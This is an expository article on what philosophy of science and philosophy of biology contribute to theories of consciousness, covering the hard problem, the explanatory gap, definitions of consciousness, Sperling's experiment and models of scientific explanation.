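# What philosophy of science and philosophy of biology contribute to a theory of consciousness

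## What a theory of consciousness has to explain, and what philosophers contribute

By consciousness, philosophers and neuroscientists usually mean experience, such as seeing a colour, tasting coffee or having a toothache. A theory of consciousness tries to explain why some creatures and some brain states are conscious and others are not, and why experiences differ from one another in the ways they do. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed many such theories. They disagree about the answers, what a theory should explain, what would count as explaining it, and which experiments could settle the matter. Much of the philosophical work on consciousness concerns the last three questions, and it draws on the philosophy of science and the philosophy of biology.

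### Phenomenal and access consciousness

When decay reaches the inside of a tooth, nerves carry signals to the brain, and the person chews on the other side and telephones a dentist. The tooth also hurts. The standard way of describing that last fact comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for there being something it is like for a creature to be in a state, such as having a toothache. Here, "consciousness" without a qualifier will mean phenomenal consciousness.

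The phrase picks out the phenomenon without breaking it down into anything simpler. Ned Block, the philosopher who did most to fix the terminology, wrote in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. He could only point to it, using rough synonyms such as "experience" and examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. He thought that one had to point carefully, because the word "consciousness" covers several different things and people slide from one to another without noticing. He compared this to a group of seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters who had a single term for heat and temperature. When they compared two heat sources, source A came out hotter if they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but source B came out hotter if they tested how much ice each could melt in a given time.

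Block most wanted to distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of a mental content for reasoning, report and the control of action. A toothache is normally access-conscious too, because the sufferer can reason from it (it started after the ice cream, so perhaps a filling has gone), act on it and describe it to the dentist. Block gave report the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states.

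Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness ordinarily occur together, so the case for distinguishing them rests on examples in which they seem to separate. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when made to guess, they can often tell a vertical line from a horizontal one. Block asked his readers to imagine a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt these guesses at will, so that the knowledge that there is a line comes to mind without any visual experience of it. That perceptual state would have access without phenomenal character. For the reverse case, he described someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been running outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person had a phenomenally conscious experience of the drill all along but gained access to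 it only at noon. A dull toothache that goes unnoticed during a good film may be similar, though a critic can reply that the pain stopped for a while.

Superblindsight is imaginary, and Block claimed only that such cases are conceivable. In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Block (1996) allowed that the concepts of phenomenal and access consciousness might still pick out the same thing in the brain, just as the concepts of water and H2O pick out the same substance. The distinction still matters for arguments about the function of consciousness. Several authors had argued that because blindsight patients lack consciousness of a stimulus and also fail to use information about it, the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. Block objected that these patients lack both kinds of consciousness. Access consciousness makes information usable by definition,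 but the argument from blindsight leaves open whether the felt side of experience contributes anything.

### Subjectivity, the explanatory gap and the hard problem

Subjectivity is the fact that experience is had from a point of view, by and for a particular subject, as a toothache is always somebody's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness*, experiences can no more exist without a subject than waves can exist without the sea. The subject need not be a soul or a rich personal self, and an animal with no concept of itself might still have a point of view.

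Nagel argued that consciousness is so hard to fit into science because it is subjective. A zoologist can learn a great deal about how bats find their way by echolocation. But if she tries to imagine hanging upside down and navigating by shrieks, she learns at best what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought one individual can take up another's point of view, as a person who has had toothache can with someone who has it now, but that this gets harder the more the two creatures differ.

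Nagel then compared this with ordinary scientific explanation. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning, because physics describes the electrical discharge and leaves out how the flash looks to people. Scientists usually get closer to the nature of a thing by setting aside the human point of view. But setting aside the sufferer's point of view on a toothache leaves out what needed explaining. Nagel concluded that nobody yet has a conception of how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true, though he thought it would be a mistake to infer that it is false.

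The philosopher Joseph Levine named this difficulty the explanatory gap. His paper *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) compares two statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre that stands in here for whatever the physical basis of pain turns out to be. People knew heat by its causes and effects before they knew what it was. For instance, it expands the mercury in a thermometer and makes some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules bring these effects about, which leaves nothing about heat to explain except the sensation of warmth, which is itself an experience. C-fibres explain part of pain in the same way. A sharp object excites nerve endings, which excite the fibres, and the fibres set off avoidance. But the concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about the firing explains why it should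 feel that way rather than some other way.

Physicists accept the value of the gravitational constant without deriving it from anything deeper, and one might likewise accept the link between C-fibres and pain as a brute fact. Levine replied that experience arises only in highly organised physical systems, and that a brute fact would be odd at that level because materialists expect everything above fundamental physics to be intelligible through some mechanism. He conceded that he had no worked-out account of what makes a connection intelligible, so his reply depends on the reader's sense of what calls for explanation. He also pointed to a practical problem. Suppose that aliens with hydraulic nervous systems behave exactly as people in pain do. If nobody can see why C-fibre firing hurts, nobody can tell whether the opening of a valve in an alien would hurt as well. As Levine said, none of this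 shows that materialism is false, because his claim concerned only what we can understand and know.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated the easy problems of consciousness from the hard problem. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, directs attention, controls behaviour, and sleeps and wakes. They are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers guessed that working out the details would take a century or two. Each is about how a system performs some function, which we explain by finding the mechanism that performs it. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. Once we know how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, it is a conceptual mistake to say we still haven't explained how it is a gene, because that is all it means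 to be a gene. But even with a full account of how the brain detects tooth damage and organises the response, we can still reasonably ask why it hurts.

By "function" Chalmers meant any causal role in producing behaviour, not the narrower sense of what something is designed to do, which is closer to what biologists mean when they ask what a trait is for. He left open whether experience has a function, and denied only that explaining the function would automatically explain the experience.

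Some researchers expect a good theory to close the gap, as chemistry did for water, and others hope to narrow it by explaining particular aspects of experience. Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, also describe a group who think that intuitions about the gap mislead and that scientists should ignore them. One reason for moderate hope is that experiences have structure. Redness has a definite place in a space of colours that differ along several dimensions, and a neural theory might account for that arrangement, even if redness looks inexplicable when treated as a simple, isolated quality. Toothaches too can be sharp or throbbing, mild or severe. A theory that predicted such differences would explain a good deal, though Levine could still ask why the states feel like anything.

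### From neural correlates to competing theories

For some time neuroscientists made progress without trying to close the gap. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for research into the neural correlates of consciousness, meaning brain activity that reliably accompanies a conscious state. Seth and Bayne define a correlate more formally as the smallest set of neural events that together suffice for the state. Researchers with very different views of the mind could take part, because looking for a correlate didn't commit them to an explanation. A typical experiment compares brain activity when a person notices a stimulus with activity when the same stimulus goes unnoticed. But noticing something also changes what the person attends to, remembers and reports, so the difference may reflect the preconditions or consequences of the experience. Crick and Koch's early candidate was synchronised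 oscillation in the cortex at 35 to 75 cycles a second. According to Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, the idea that oscillations at around 40 cycles are uniquely tied to consciousness has since lost favour because of the evidence.

Attention has since shifted to theories that try to say why a given kind of brain activity goes with experience. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a survey that counted more than 200 approaches. Four of them recur throughout the philosophical debate:

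- **Global neuronal workspace theory.** A content becomes conscious when a network of neurons spread widely across the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. The toothache is conscious because the news of it has gone everywhere.
- **Integrated information theory.** Its proponents start from features that they take every experience to have, such as being unified and specific, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that consciousness is the system's integrated cause-effect structure, whatever the system computes or does.
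- **Recurrent processing theory.** Signals that sweep forward through the sensory areas of the brain remain unconscious, and experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Local loops of this kind are enough, even if the person cannot report anything. Most of the evidence comes from vision.
- **Higher-order theories.** A mental state is conscious when the brain also represents or monitors that state in a suitable way. A signal of tooth damage could steer chewing unconsciously, and it would hurt only if some further state were about it.

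A fifth approach, predictive processing, is mainly a general account of how the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, and several theories of consciousness build on it. Advocates of these five approaches set out their positions for a public debate that began in 2022. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which the advocates co-wrote, reports more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is. Stanislas Dehaene, for the workspace theory, wanted to explain which processes require consciousness as well as what a person experiences at a given moment. Stephen Fleming, for higher-order theories, wanted to explain the presence or absence of experience. Melanie Boly, for integrated information theory, added the question of why particular experiences feel as they do. More brain data alone will not settle which of these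 a theory should explain.

### What the two disciplines study

Questions about consciousness concern, roughly, what it is, how it comes to exist, and why it exists, in the sense of what difference it makes to the systems that have it. Philosophers of science study what makes something an explanation, how scientists establish that an instrument measures what it should, what a model may simplify or leave out, and when a failed prediction should count against a theory. These issues all arise in the study of consciousness. If a patient rates the pain of a toothache at seven out of ten, for example, there is no independent gauge to check the rating against, so it is hard to establish what the seven measures. If brain scans then conflict with a theory, the fault may lie in the theory or in the assumption that the ratings were accurate.

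Philosophy of biology is the part of philosophy of science concerned with what biologists know and how they come to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Biology* distinguishes three kinds of work. Some philosophers test general claims about science on biological cases, for example by asking whether molecular genetics reduces Mendelian genetics to chemistry. Others clarify concepts that biologists use, such as function, adaptation, fitness and organism. Others apply biology to traditional philosophical topics such as ethics and the mind.

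The work on concepts can be technical. "The fittest survive" looks empty if "fittest" just means "those that survive". In the 1970s philosophers answered that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to leave offspring, much as a fair die has a tendency to land on each side equally often. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Biology* credits Elliott Sober with another distinction, between the features natural selection favours and those that come along with them. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the thumping sound came along with the pumping. An evolutionary explanation of the heart therefore has to cite the pumping, even though both features spread together. One can likewise ask whether natural selection favoured the painfulness of a toothache or whether the painfulness came along with something else that was favoured.

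Philosophy of biology developed rather late within the philosophy of science. In 1959 J. J. C. Smart compared biology to radio engineering, an application of physics and chemistry with no laws of its own, and in 1969 the zoologist Ernst Mayr complained that books on the philosophy of science were really about physics. David Hull's *Philosophy of Biological Science* appeared in a prominent philosophy series in 1974. Robert Brandon, an early member of the field, recalled knowing five philosophers of biology in the late 1970s, and by 1986 there were enough to fill a new journal, *Biology and Philosophy*. The late start is not entirely settled, since Byron's 2007 count of publications found philosophers of science writing properly about biology from the 1930s.

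Some philosophers claim that a model of what subjectivity does for an organism falls under both philosophy of science and philosophy of biology. Like any scientific model, it raises questions about explanation and evidence. It also raises questions about function, organisms and evolutionary history, because it assigns a role to a feature of living things.

The tasks that these disciplines take on depend on one another, roughly in this order:

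1. Say what the word "consciousness" is to pick out, without building a favourite theory into the definition.
2. Decide what kind of explanation would satisfy, given the gap between mechanisms and feelings.
3. Find ways to measure consciousness while there is no agreed theory to vouch for the measures.
4. Draw predictions from each theory and say in advance which results would tell against it.
5. Examine the arguments meant to exclude whole classes of theory before any experiment.
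6. Work out what it would mean for consciousness to have a biological function, and whether that makes explaining subjectivity a task for philosophers of biology.
7. Build models of what experience does for animals, and ask whether evidence from evolutionary history can test them.

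## Defining consciousness before studying it

Chemists agreed on which liquid was water long before anyone knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. They could point to rain and rivers, and tell water from alcohol by its boiling point. Most of them believed until the 1780s that water was an element, but if they had defined it as one, the discovery of its composition would have implied that water did not exist.

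An early definition of consciousness should similarly direct different researchers to the same phenomenon and leave them free to find out what it is. If "consciousness" means the broadcasting of content across the brain, the global neuronal workspace theory is true by definition and no experiment can test it. If it means a non-physical property, a materialist has to conclude that nobody has ever been conscious, even of pain.

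### Definition by example

Nagel's formula, that a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, doesn't refer to brain processes or behaviour, so supporters of almost any theory can accept it. But it is less useful for showing people what "consciousness" refers to, because it helps only those who already understand the formula. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016) that "what-it's-like-ness", "qualia" and "stream of experience" are near-synonyms, and that replacing one with another doesn't help a reader who doubts them all.

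He had in mind Keith Frankish, who defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, although people are disposed to judge that it does. Frankish had argued that anyone who disagrees faces a dilemma. If they describe phenomenal consciousness richly, as something private and infallibly known, probably nothing fits the description. If they describe it too thinly, they end up describing something else, such as the disposition to make those judgements.

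Schwitzgebel also rejected two ways of defining consciousness that work for other terms. One can define a rectangle by its parts, as a four-sided figure with right angles, but the concept of consciousness has no agreed parts. One can define a heart by its function, as the organ that pumps blood, but researchers disagree about what consciousness does, if it does anything.

He proposed to define it by example instead. His positive examples include seeing the page in front of you, feeling a headache, picturing the Eiffel Tower, feeling sudden fear on the road, and dreaming. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the release of growth hormone, your standing ability to say what six times four is, and a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it. Phenomenal consciousness is then the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and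 the negative ones lack.

Defining consciousness by listing examples and non-examples works only if one category stands out. Schwitzgebel imagined teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right. She could in principle conclude that "rectangle" means a rectangular thing on the left, but children don't think like that, and he trusted adults to interpret examples of consciousness just as sensibly. He also kept disputed cases off both lists. Some researchers think people constantly feel their feet in their shoes, and others think people feel them only when they attend to them. Putting this case or snail experience on either list would settle by definition a question that researchers still debate.

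Frankish accepted that the examples give illusionists and their opponents a neutral explanandum, something both sides can try to explain. He denied that the examples establish anything substantial enough to refute illusionism. The neutral explanandum is the part that is useful to a science of consciousness.

He later raised another difficulty, which Downes (2023) summarised in *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith*. People have no real answer when asked what seeing blue and feeling pain have in common, since seeing blue is just seeing blue. Schwitzgebel answered that the word can stand for whatever the examples share, even if nobody can yet describe it. That is a fair answer if the examples do share something. His negative examples also assume a little more than they seem to, because the main evidence that nobody experiences the masked picture is that nobody reports it.

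### Definition by report

Researchers use operational definitions, which tie a term to a procedure, because a list of examples does not specify what to record. Under the most common one, a person counts as conscious of a stimulus if they report it. Reporting a stimulus normally requires access to it, so a study of phenomenal consciousness that uses this definition could become a study of access consciousness without anyone noticing.

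In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), the psychologist George Sperling studied how much a person can see in one glance. He showed cards to five trained observers for a twentieth of a second and had them write down everything they could. The largest displays held twelve letters and digits in three rows of four. Observers got about 4.3 symbols right on average, and did about as well with displays of six or eight. Longer exposures, up to half a second, made no systematic difference. Yet observers in such experiments had long insisted that they saw more than they could report.

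Sperling got round the limit by borrowing a method from schools. An examiner can find out roughly how much a pupil knows by asking about a small part of the course, provided the pupil doesn't know in advance which part. As the display went off, Sperling sounded a high, middle or low tone, and the observer wrote down only the top, middle or bottom row. The observers averaged about three of the four symbols in that row. They could not have known which row to prepare, so a similar share of the other rows must have been available too. Three rows at about three symbols each makes about nine. He then moved the tone earlier and later:

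| When the tone sounded | Correct in the chosen row | Symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the display | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the display ended | 76% | 9.1 |
| 1 second after the display | 38% | 4.6 |
| No tone, report everything | not applicable | 4.3 |

Most of the extra information was gone within a second. Sperling estimated that lucky guesses could add at most about 0.4 of a symbol to these scores.

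Under Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, the observers can be said to have experienced all or nearly all twelve symbols and gained access to about four before the rest faded. This interpretation accepts the observers' own reports of what they saw.

Without the distinction, being conscious of a symbol means having access to it, so the observers were conscious of about four. Their brains briefly held information about the others unconsciously, and the tone determined which part of it became conscious. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the observers insisted that they saw more. Perhaps they were conscious that there were three full rows of letters and digits, which they could easily have reported, but not of which letters and digits these were.

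Schlicht (2012) took an intermediate position in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, denying that the evidence shows experiences that people cannot access. On this reading, people may experience more than they actually access, but everything they experience is accessible. A book on a shelf is accessible even when nobody is reading it. Similarly, each row of Sperling's display was briefly accessible, because the right tone would have brought it into the report.

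The numbers fit all three readings, and defining consciousness by report is a poor way to decide between them. Under that definition, an observer who reports four symbols from the whole display is conscious of four. If the same observer sees the same display and reports three symbols from the top row, the definition counts three as conscious and leaves open whether the observer was conscious of the eight symbols that nobody asked about.

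The choice of definition also affects brain research. Suppose neuroscientists compare the brain's responses to letters that people report and letters that they don't. If Block is right, people may be conscious of both sets, and the comparison isolates access, whereas if consciousness is access, the comparison isolates consciousness. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, suggested starting with cases in which people are completely confident about their experience, finding the kind of neural activity that underlies it, and then looking for that activity in parts of the mind that reports cannot reach. A sceptic can reply that the clear cases all involve access as well, so the activity may underlie access, or consciousness and access together.

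One option is to treat reports as evidence of consciousness, not as its definition. Negro, Corcoran and colleagues, in *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science*, compare this with the discovery of the electron. Physicists recorded where cathode rays struck a plate, inferred from those records that something had deflected the rays, and from the deflection that there were negatively charged particles. Scientists could likewise infer experiences from reports.

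Others object that a person's experience is already both the evidence and the thing to explain, so research has to start from it directly, as proponents of integrated information theory do. A few philosophers, including Elizabeth Irvine, would instead drop phenomenal consciousness as a scientific target.

### Kleiner's grounding

In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Johannes Kleiner (2019) used the term "grounding" for what any research on consciousness presupposes. By his formal definition, a grounding has at least two parts, an explicit definition of the thing under study and an explicit account of the methods for studying it, including what counts as an experiment.

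Kleiner thought that the field had mostly relied on a grounding from Chalmers. As Kleiner reconstructs it, every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and scientific explanations account only for structure in space and time and for causal roles in behaviour. The phenomenal aspects of consciousness are those that have neither such structure nor such a role. The method is to look for "psychophysical laws" that connect them to physical processes. The claim that these aspects have no causal role in behaviour is stronger than Chalmers's 1995 position, which left open whether experience has a function.

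Kleiner's most serious objection concerns experiments. Suppose two rival laws link the same brain activity to different experiences, and researchers test them by scanning people's brains, collecting their reports and saving everything on a hard drive. If physical causes alone determine what ends up on the hard drive, the data will be the same whichever law is true, and the experiment cannot decide between them. The same problem applies to conversations about experience, because speech travels as sound waves, which are also physical. Kleiner granted that his version of the argument about communication is not yet a formal proof and may contain hidden assumptions. He also objected that Chalmers's definition of the phenomenal depends on explanation and causation, and philosophers still dispute what these are.

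Kleiner's own grounding starts from a class of creatures, C, that researchers provisionally take to be conscious, such as adult humans. He defines conscious experience as all the impressions, feelings, thoughts, perceptions and so on that such a subject has at an instant. Chalmers had separated phenomenal concepts of mind from psychological ones, which concern causal roles. Kleiner instead separates the aspects of experience that researchers can match across people from those they cannot. An aspect is non-collatable if and only if there is no reasonable method of establishing its identity across different subjects in C. He defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects. For example, two people may both call the sky blue, receive the same wavelengths and show similar brain activity, and still have no way of telling whether blue looks the same to both.

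Kleiner's methodology relies on the fact that people can often agree about how their experiences are related even when they cannot compare the experiences themselves. Each person labels their own experiences. Kleiner's "experience space" consists of the set of labels, E, and the relations that everyone agrees on, such as similarity and intensity. An automorphism is an exchange of labels that leaves all these relations intact, and the automorphisms of E form a group, Aut(E). Two labels e and e′ are equivalent if some s in Aut(E) gives s(e) = e′. According to Kleiner, the usual methods of science can refer only to whole classes of equivalent labels.

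Suppose, for instance, that people label three tastes a, b and c, and the only relation they agree on is similarity: a resembles b, b resembles c, and a does not resemble c. Exchanging a and c preserves these relations, but exchanging a and b does not, because the taste newly labelled a would then resemble c. The classes are therefore {b} and {a, c}. Researchers can refer to b in different people without ambiguity, as the taste that resembles both others, but one person's a may be another person's c. If people also agreed that a is stronger than c, exchanging a and c would no longer preserve every relation, and all three labels would have a shared meaning.

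Kleiner argued that even when some ambiguity remains, a mathematical theory can connect individual labels to physical states, provided its laws have a matching symmetry, much as a theory in physics must give the same results in different coordinate systems.

This grounding leaves open whether the privacy of experience is something deep or only a consequence of how brains are built. But it depends on a prior guess about who is conscious, which Kleiner accepts as a revisable starting point, and on everyone agreeing about the relations between experiences. A referee doubted that these relations are strictly comparable across people, and Kleiner conceded that his formalism has to ignore any that are not. The formalism's basic definition of experience is a few examples and the near-synonym "lives through", so the mathematics rests on the same kind of definition by example that Schwitzgebel defended.

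### Whether it is too early to define consciousness

When Crick and Koch called for research on neural correlates in 1990, they declined to define consciousness precisely. They thought everyone had a rough idea of what the word meant, and that a formal definition at that stage would probably mislead researchers or restrict them too much. They later pointed out that the word "gene" is also hard to define, even though biologists know a great deal about genes.

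The biologist Tecumseh Fitch and the philosophers Colin Allen and Adina Roskies also warn, in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), that terms such as "qualia" come from intuition and introspection and may not correspond to anything in biology. If a researcher defines qualia as whatever is left of perception once every function has been taken away, the definition already implies, before any biological research, that qualia do nothing for the organism.

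They describe how psychologists revised a similar concept. "Declarative" knowledge at first meant knowledge that people can put into words, such as that Paris is the capital of France, as opposed to a skill such as riding a bicycle. That definition excludes every animal without language, so researchers began to treat an animal's trained lever presses as a kind of report. They then found that declarative learning relies on the hippocampus and nearby regions, while learning skills relies on other circuits. Psychologists kept the word but came to base the concept on behaviour and the brain.

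Researchers have done the same with consciousness. They trained monkeys to hold down a button whenever they saw a face, then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. The monkeys alternately pressed and released the button, just as people in this situation say they see the face and the house alternately, and the neural activity was similar in the two species. But the results bear on the monkeys' consciousness only if a button press is a report of what the monkey experiences, an assumption scientists bring to the experiment.

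People who object to postponing definitions usually argue that every experiment already contains one. In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) give the example of masking. Researchers who compare trials with and without a mask and call the difference consciousness have adopted a definition, whether or not they wrote it down, and their data are informative only relative to that definition. Francken and colleagues ask researchers to state their definition in each experiment. They suspect that the two sides in the dispute over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the brain may disagree partly because they mean different things by the word.

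The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Crick and Koch objected to fixing a precise definition too soon, and Francken and colleagues object to hidden ones. Fitch and colleagues share both concerns, since they want authors to be explicit and willing to revise their concepts. An explicit, provisional definition would satisfy all of them, but results are hard to combine if each laboratory revises its definition separately. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* more cautiously proposes studying perception, emotion, memory, thought and other kinds of awareness one by one and seeing later whether they have a common basis.

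### What researchers mean, and what a theory should answer

Francken and colleagues also measured how far the field is from a shared definition. They analysed how 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019 answered 22 questions. They counted an answer as consensus only when more than 75% of respondents leaned the same way.

Interpretations of Sperling's experiment differ over whether there is phenomenal content beyond what people can cognitively access, and 60.6% of respondents thought there is. Only 34.5% thought that consciousness requires higher-order states, which are mental states about other mental states. Although 67.5% expected a full explanation of functions and behaviour to leave something out, 67.3% thought that a complete biophysical explanation is possible. The only general question that produced a consensus was about Mary, an imaginary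 scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. Most respondents (89.6%) thought that she learns something new when she leaves it.

Respondents' definitions of consciousness correlated modestly with the theories they favoured. Those who favoured higher-order theories tended to deny that there is phenomenal content beyond access (a correlation of −0.24), and those who favoured integrated information theory tended to affirm it (0.30). People may choose a theory to suit their definition, or the reverse. Either way, a neutral definition is harder to find.

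Respondents agreed more about measurement. When they ranked the best measures of conscious perception, they most often chose a subjective report of having seen the stimulus. But 64.6% thought that progress requires separating the neural correlate of consciousness from its prerequisites and consequences, and the processes involved in reporting are among those consequences.

The respondents chose to take part, and about 39% were graduate students, so the figures are only a rough guide to the field. The survey did not define phenomenal and access consciousness. It also did not ask respondents for their own definition of consciousness, partly because the organisers expected many to find this difficult.

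If researchers cannot agree on a definition, they might still agree on a list of questions. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, argue that rival theories are hard to compare because their proponents set out to explain different things. They wanted questions that were few, neutral between theories, connected where possible to things that scientists can observe, relevant to what consciousness does, and applicable to artificial as well as biological systems. They arrived at seven:

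1. **Phenomenal aspect.** How can physical or computational systems have subjective experience?
2. **Self.** Why is the subject who has the experience also the one who initiates action?
3. **Causation.** Does consciousness cause anything in the system, beyond being correlated with it?
4. **State.** What explains the differences between states such as waking and anaesthesia?
5. **Function.** What functional or cognitive roles go with consciousness?
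6. **Contents.** What explains the variety, structure and organisation of what people experience?
7. **Universality.** Does the theory apply to different types of system, including artificial ones?

They left out the distinction between conscious and unconscious processing because researchers often define it in terms of a particular theory. For example, the symbols that participants did not report in Sperling's experiment count as conscious on one view and unconscious on another.

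The list is still not entirely neutral. The question about the self presupposes that the subject and the initiator of action are normally the same, and Ohmura and Kuniyoshi add that an answer about subjective experience should not rely on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. A panpsychist would object that this requirement rules out a theory in advance.

Their one worked example is their own Dual-Laws Model, in which a higher level of organisation changes the rules that govern a lower level. The model addresses all seven questions, but on the phenomenal aspect it gives only a structural condition under which a system might be conscious, and they acknowledge that it does not directly explain subjective experience. A theorist can therefore address every question on the list without making progress on the hard problem. The list is more useful for showing which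 parts of consciousness two theories both try to explain, and so where they can be compared fairly.

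## What kind of explanation would count

Researchers who agree on which questions a theory of consciousness should answer may still disagree about what counts as an answer. To explain a person's experience of red when looking at a ripe tomato, one neuroscientist might offer a law that links the experience to a type of brain activity. Another might describe the machinery that processes colour, and someone else might say that the experience simply is the brain activity. Philosophers of science have studied all these forms of explanation, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

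### Laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate begins with the deductive-nomological model, and Carl Hempel gave the most influential statement of it. On this model, one explains an event by deducing it from premises that include at least one law of nature. The other premises describe the circumstances. Hempel also allowed for statistical explanations in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. An explanation of the tomato case would run like this:

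1. Whenever a person's brain is in state B, the person sees red.
2. This person's brain is in state B.
3. So this person sees red.

If the first premise is a true law, the argument meets Hempel's standard, and a scientist could use it to predict from a brain scan what someone sees. But it doesn't explain why state B goes with red rather than green, because the law simply pairs B with red. Levine, who named the explanatory gap, also thought that explanation involves deduction, but this argument would not satisfy him. As Mckilliam points out in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), Levine wanted the deduction to show why the person had to see red, given the facts about the brain.

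Hempel's model also has a well-known problem with direction. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, if state B and seeing red always occur together, we can deduce either from the other, but the deduction alone doesn't settle which explains which.

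### Mechanisms

Biologists often explain by showing how something works, and seldom by deducing events from laws. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, point out that biologists rely on diagrams and simulations as well as on statements and logic. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism, roughly, as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. A mechanistic explanation shows how these parts and operations together produce the phenomenon.

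For colour vision, the parts include three types of cone cell in the retina, which respond differently to different wavelengths of light. Other cells compare the cones' signals, and areas further on in the brain, such as V4, adjust for the surroundings. A complete explanation of this kind would show how a person picks out the ripe tomatoes, and why someone who lacks one type of cone confuses some reds and greens. Levine would say this still doesn't explain why the process feels like seeing red.

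Carl Craver, another leading advocate of mechanisms, emphasises that scientists understand a mechanism when they know what happens if they change its parts. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, apply this idea to experience. They want researchers to look for "difference-makers" instead of neural correlates of consciousness. The pattern of activity in a brain region is a difference-maker for an aspect of experience if some intervention on that pattern changes that aspect. For example, altering the activity in V4 while keeping everything else fixed might change the hue a person sees.

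Klein and colleagues think that much research on correlates already works this way, although its official aim is to find activity that suffices for an experience. For example, researchers have found activity in the fusiform face area when people see a face but not when they see a house. Nobody expects the same activity in a piece of that tissue in a petri dish to suffice for seeing a face. The experiments show what makes the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house in a person who is awake and whose brain is intact.

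An explanation of this kind always explains why one thing happened rather than another. A virus explains why someone has a fever rather than a normal temperature, but their immune system may explain why the fever is severe rather than mild. Likewise, one pattern of brain activity might explain why a person sees red rather than orange, and another why they see a colour rather than nothing. Causes can also combine. Klein and colleagues imagine someone who feels a suffocating paranoia only when they have taken marijuana and also believe that the police are at the door. A search for the one piece of brain activity that goes with the paranoia could miss this combination.

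One objection is that difference-makers are too easy to find, since a well-lit banana is a difference-maker for seeing yellow. Klein and colleagues reply that some difference-makers are much more informative than others. Many changes to the banana don't change the colour experience, and the same banana looks different in different light. Activity in V4 is probably more closely and systematically related to the colour a person sees. Even so, a complete table matching activity to hues would not explain why any of that activity is accompanied by colour experience.

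### Identities and structures

Some philosophers think this last question is a mistake. Water is H2O, and nobody asks why H2O is always accompanied by water. An explanation by identity starts from the claim that two descriptions pick out the same thing, then uses the more detailed description to explain that thing's familiar properties, as when the structure of water molecules explains why snowflakes have six sides. If seeing red is identical to a certain brain state, there is no connection between two things to explain.

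The identity is hard to justify. Chemists could study water and H2O separately and find that they behave in the same way. Levine's objection about pain and C-fibres applies equally to red.

A more modest option is to explain only the structure of experience, such as how similar red looks to other colours. If the brain states for red and orange were more alike than those for red and green, that would explain why red looks more like orange than green, but not why red looks like anything at all.

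### Describing and explaining

*Consciousness explained or described?* (Schurger and Graziano, 2022) argues that most current theories only describe consciousness. It calls a statement of how things regularly go together a law, and reserves "theory" for an account that also explains why they do. For example, heating milk reduces the risk of disease, and the explanation is that the heat kills the microorganisms responsible. Newton's formula F = Gm₁m₂/r² gives the force between two masses at a distance r, where G is a constant, but it doesn't explain how one mass acts on another. Einstein explained this by proposing that space-time can curve.

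By this standard, Schurger and Graziano argue, the leading theories are competing laws. According to each, consciousness occurs when certain conditions are met, such as the broadcast of information across the brain, a non-zero amount of integrated information, or a mental state about another mental state. None explains why meeting those conditions should feel like anything. Schurger and Graziano hold that a theory of subjective experience must bridge the explanatory gap to count as an explanation. They do not mean this as a condemnation, since most proponents of these theories never claimed to solve the hard problem, and laws can make good predictions.

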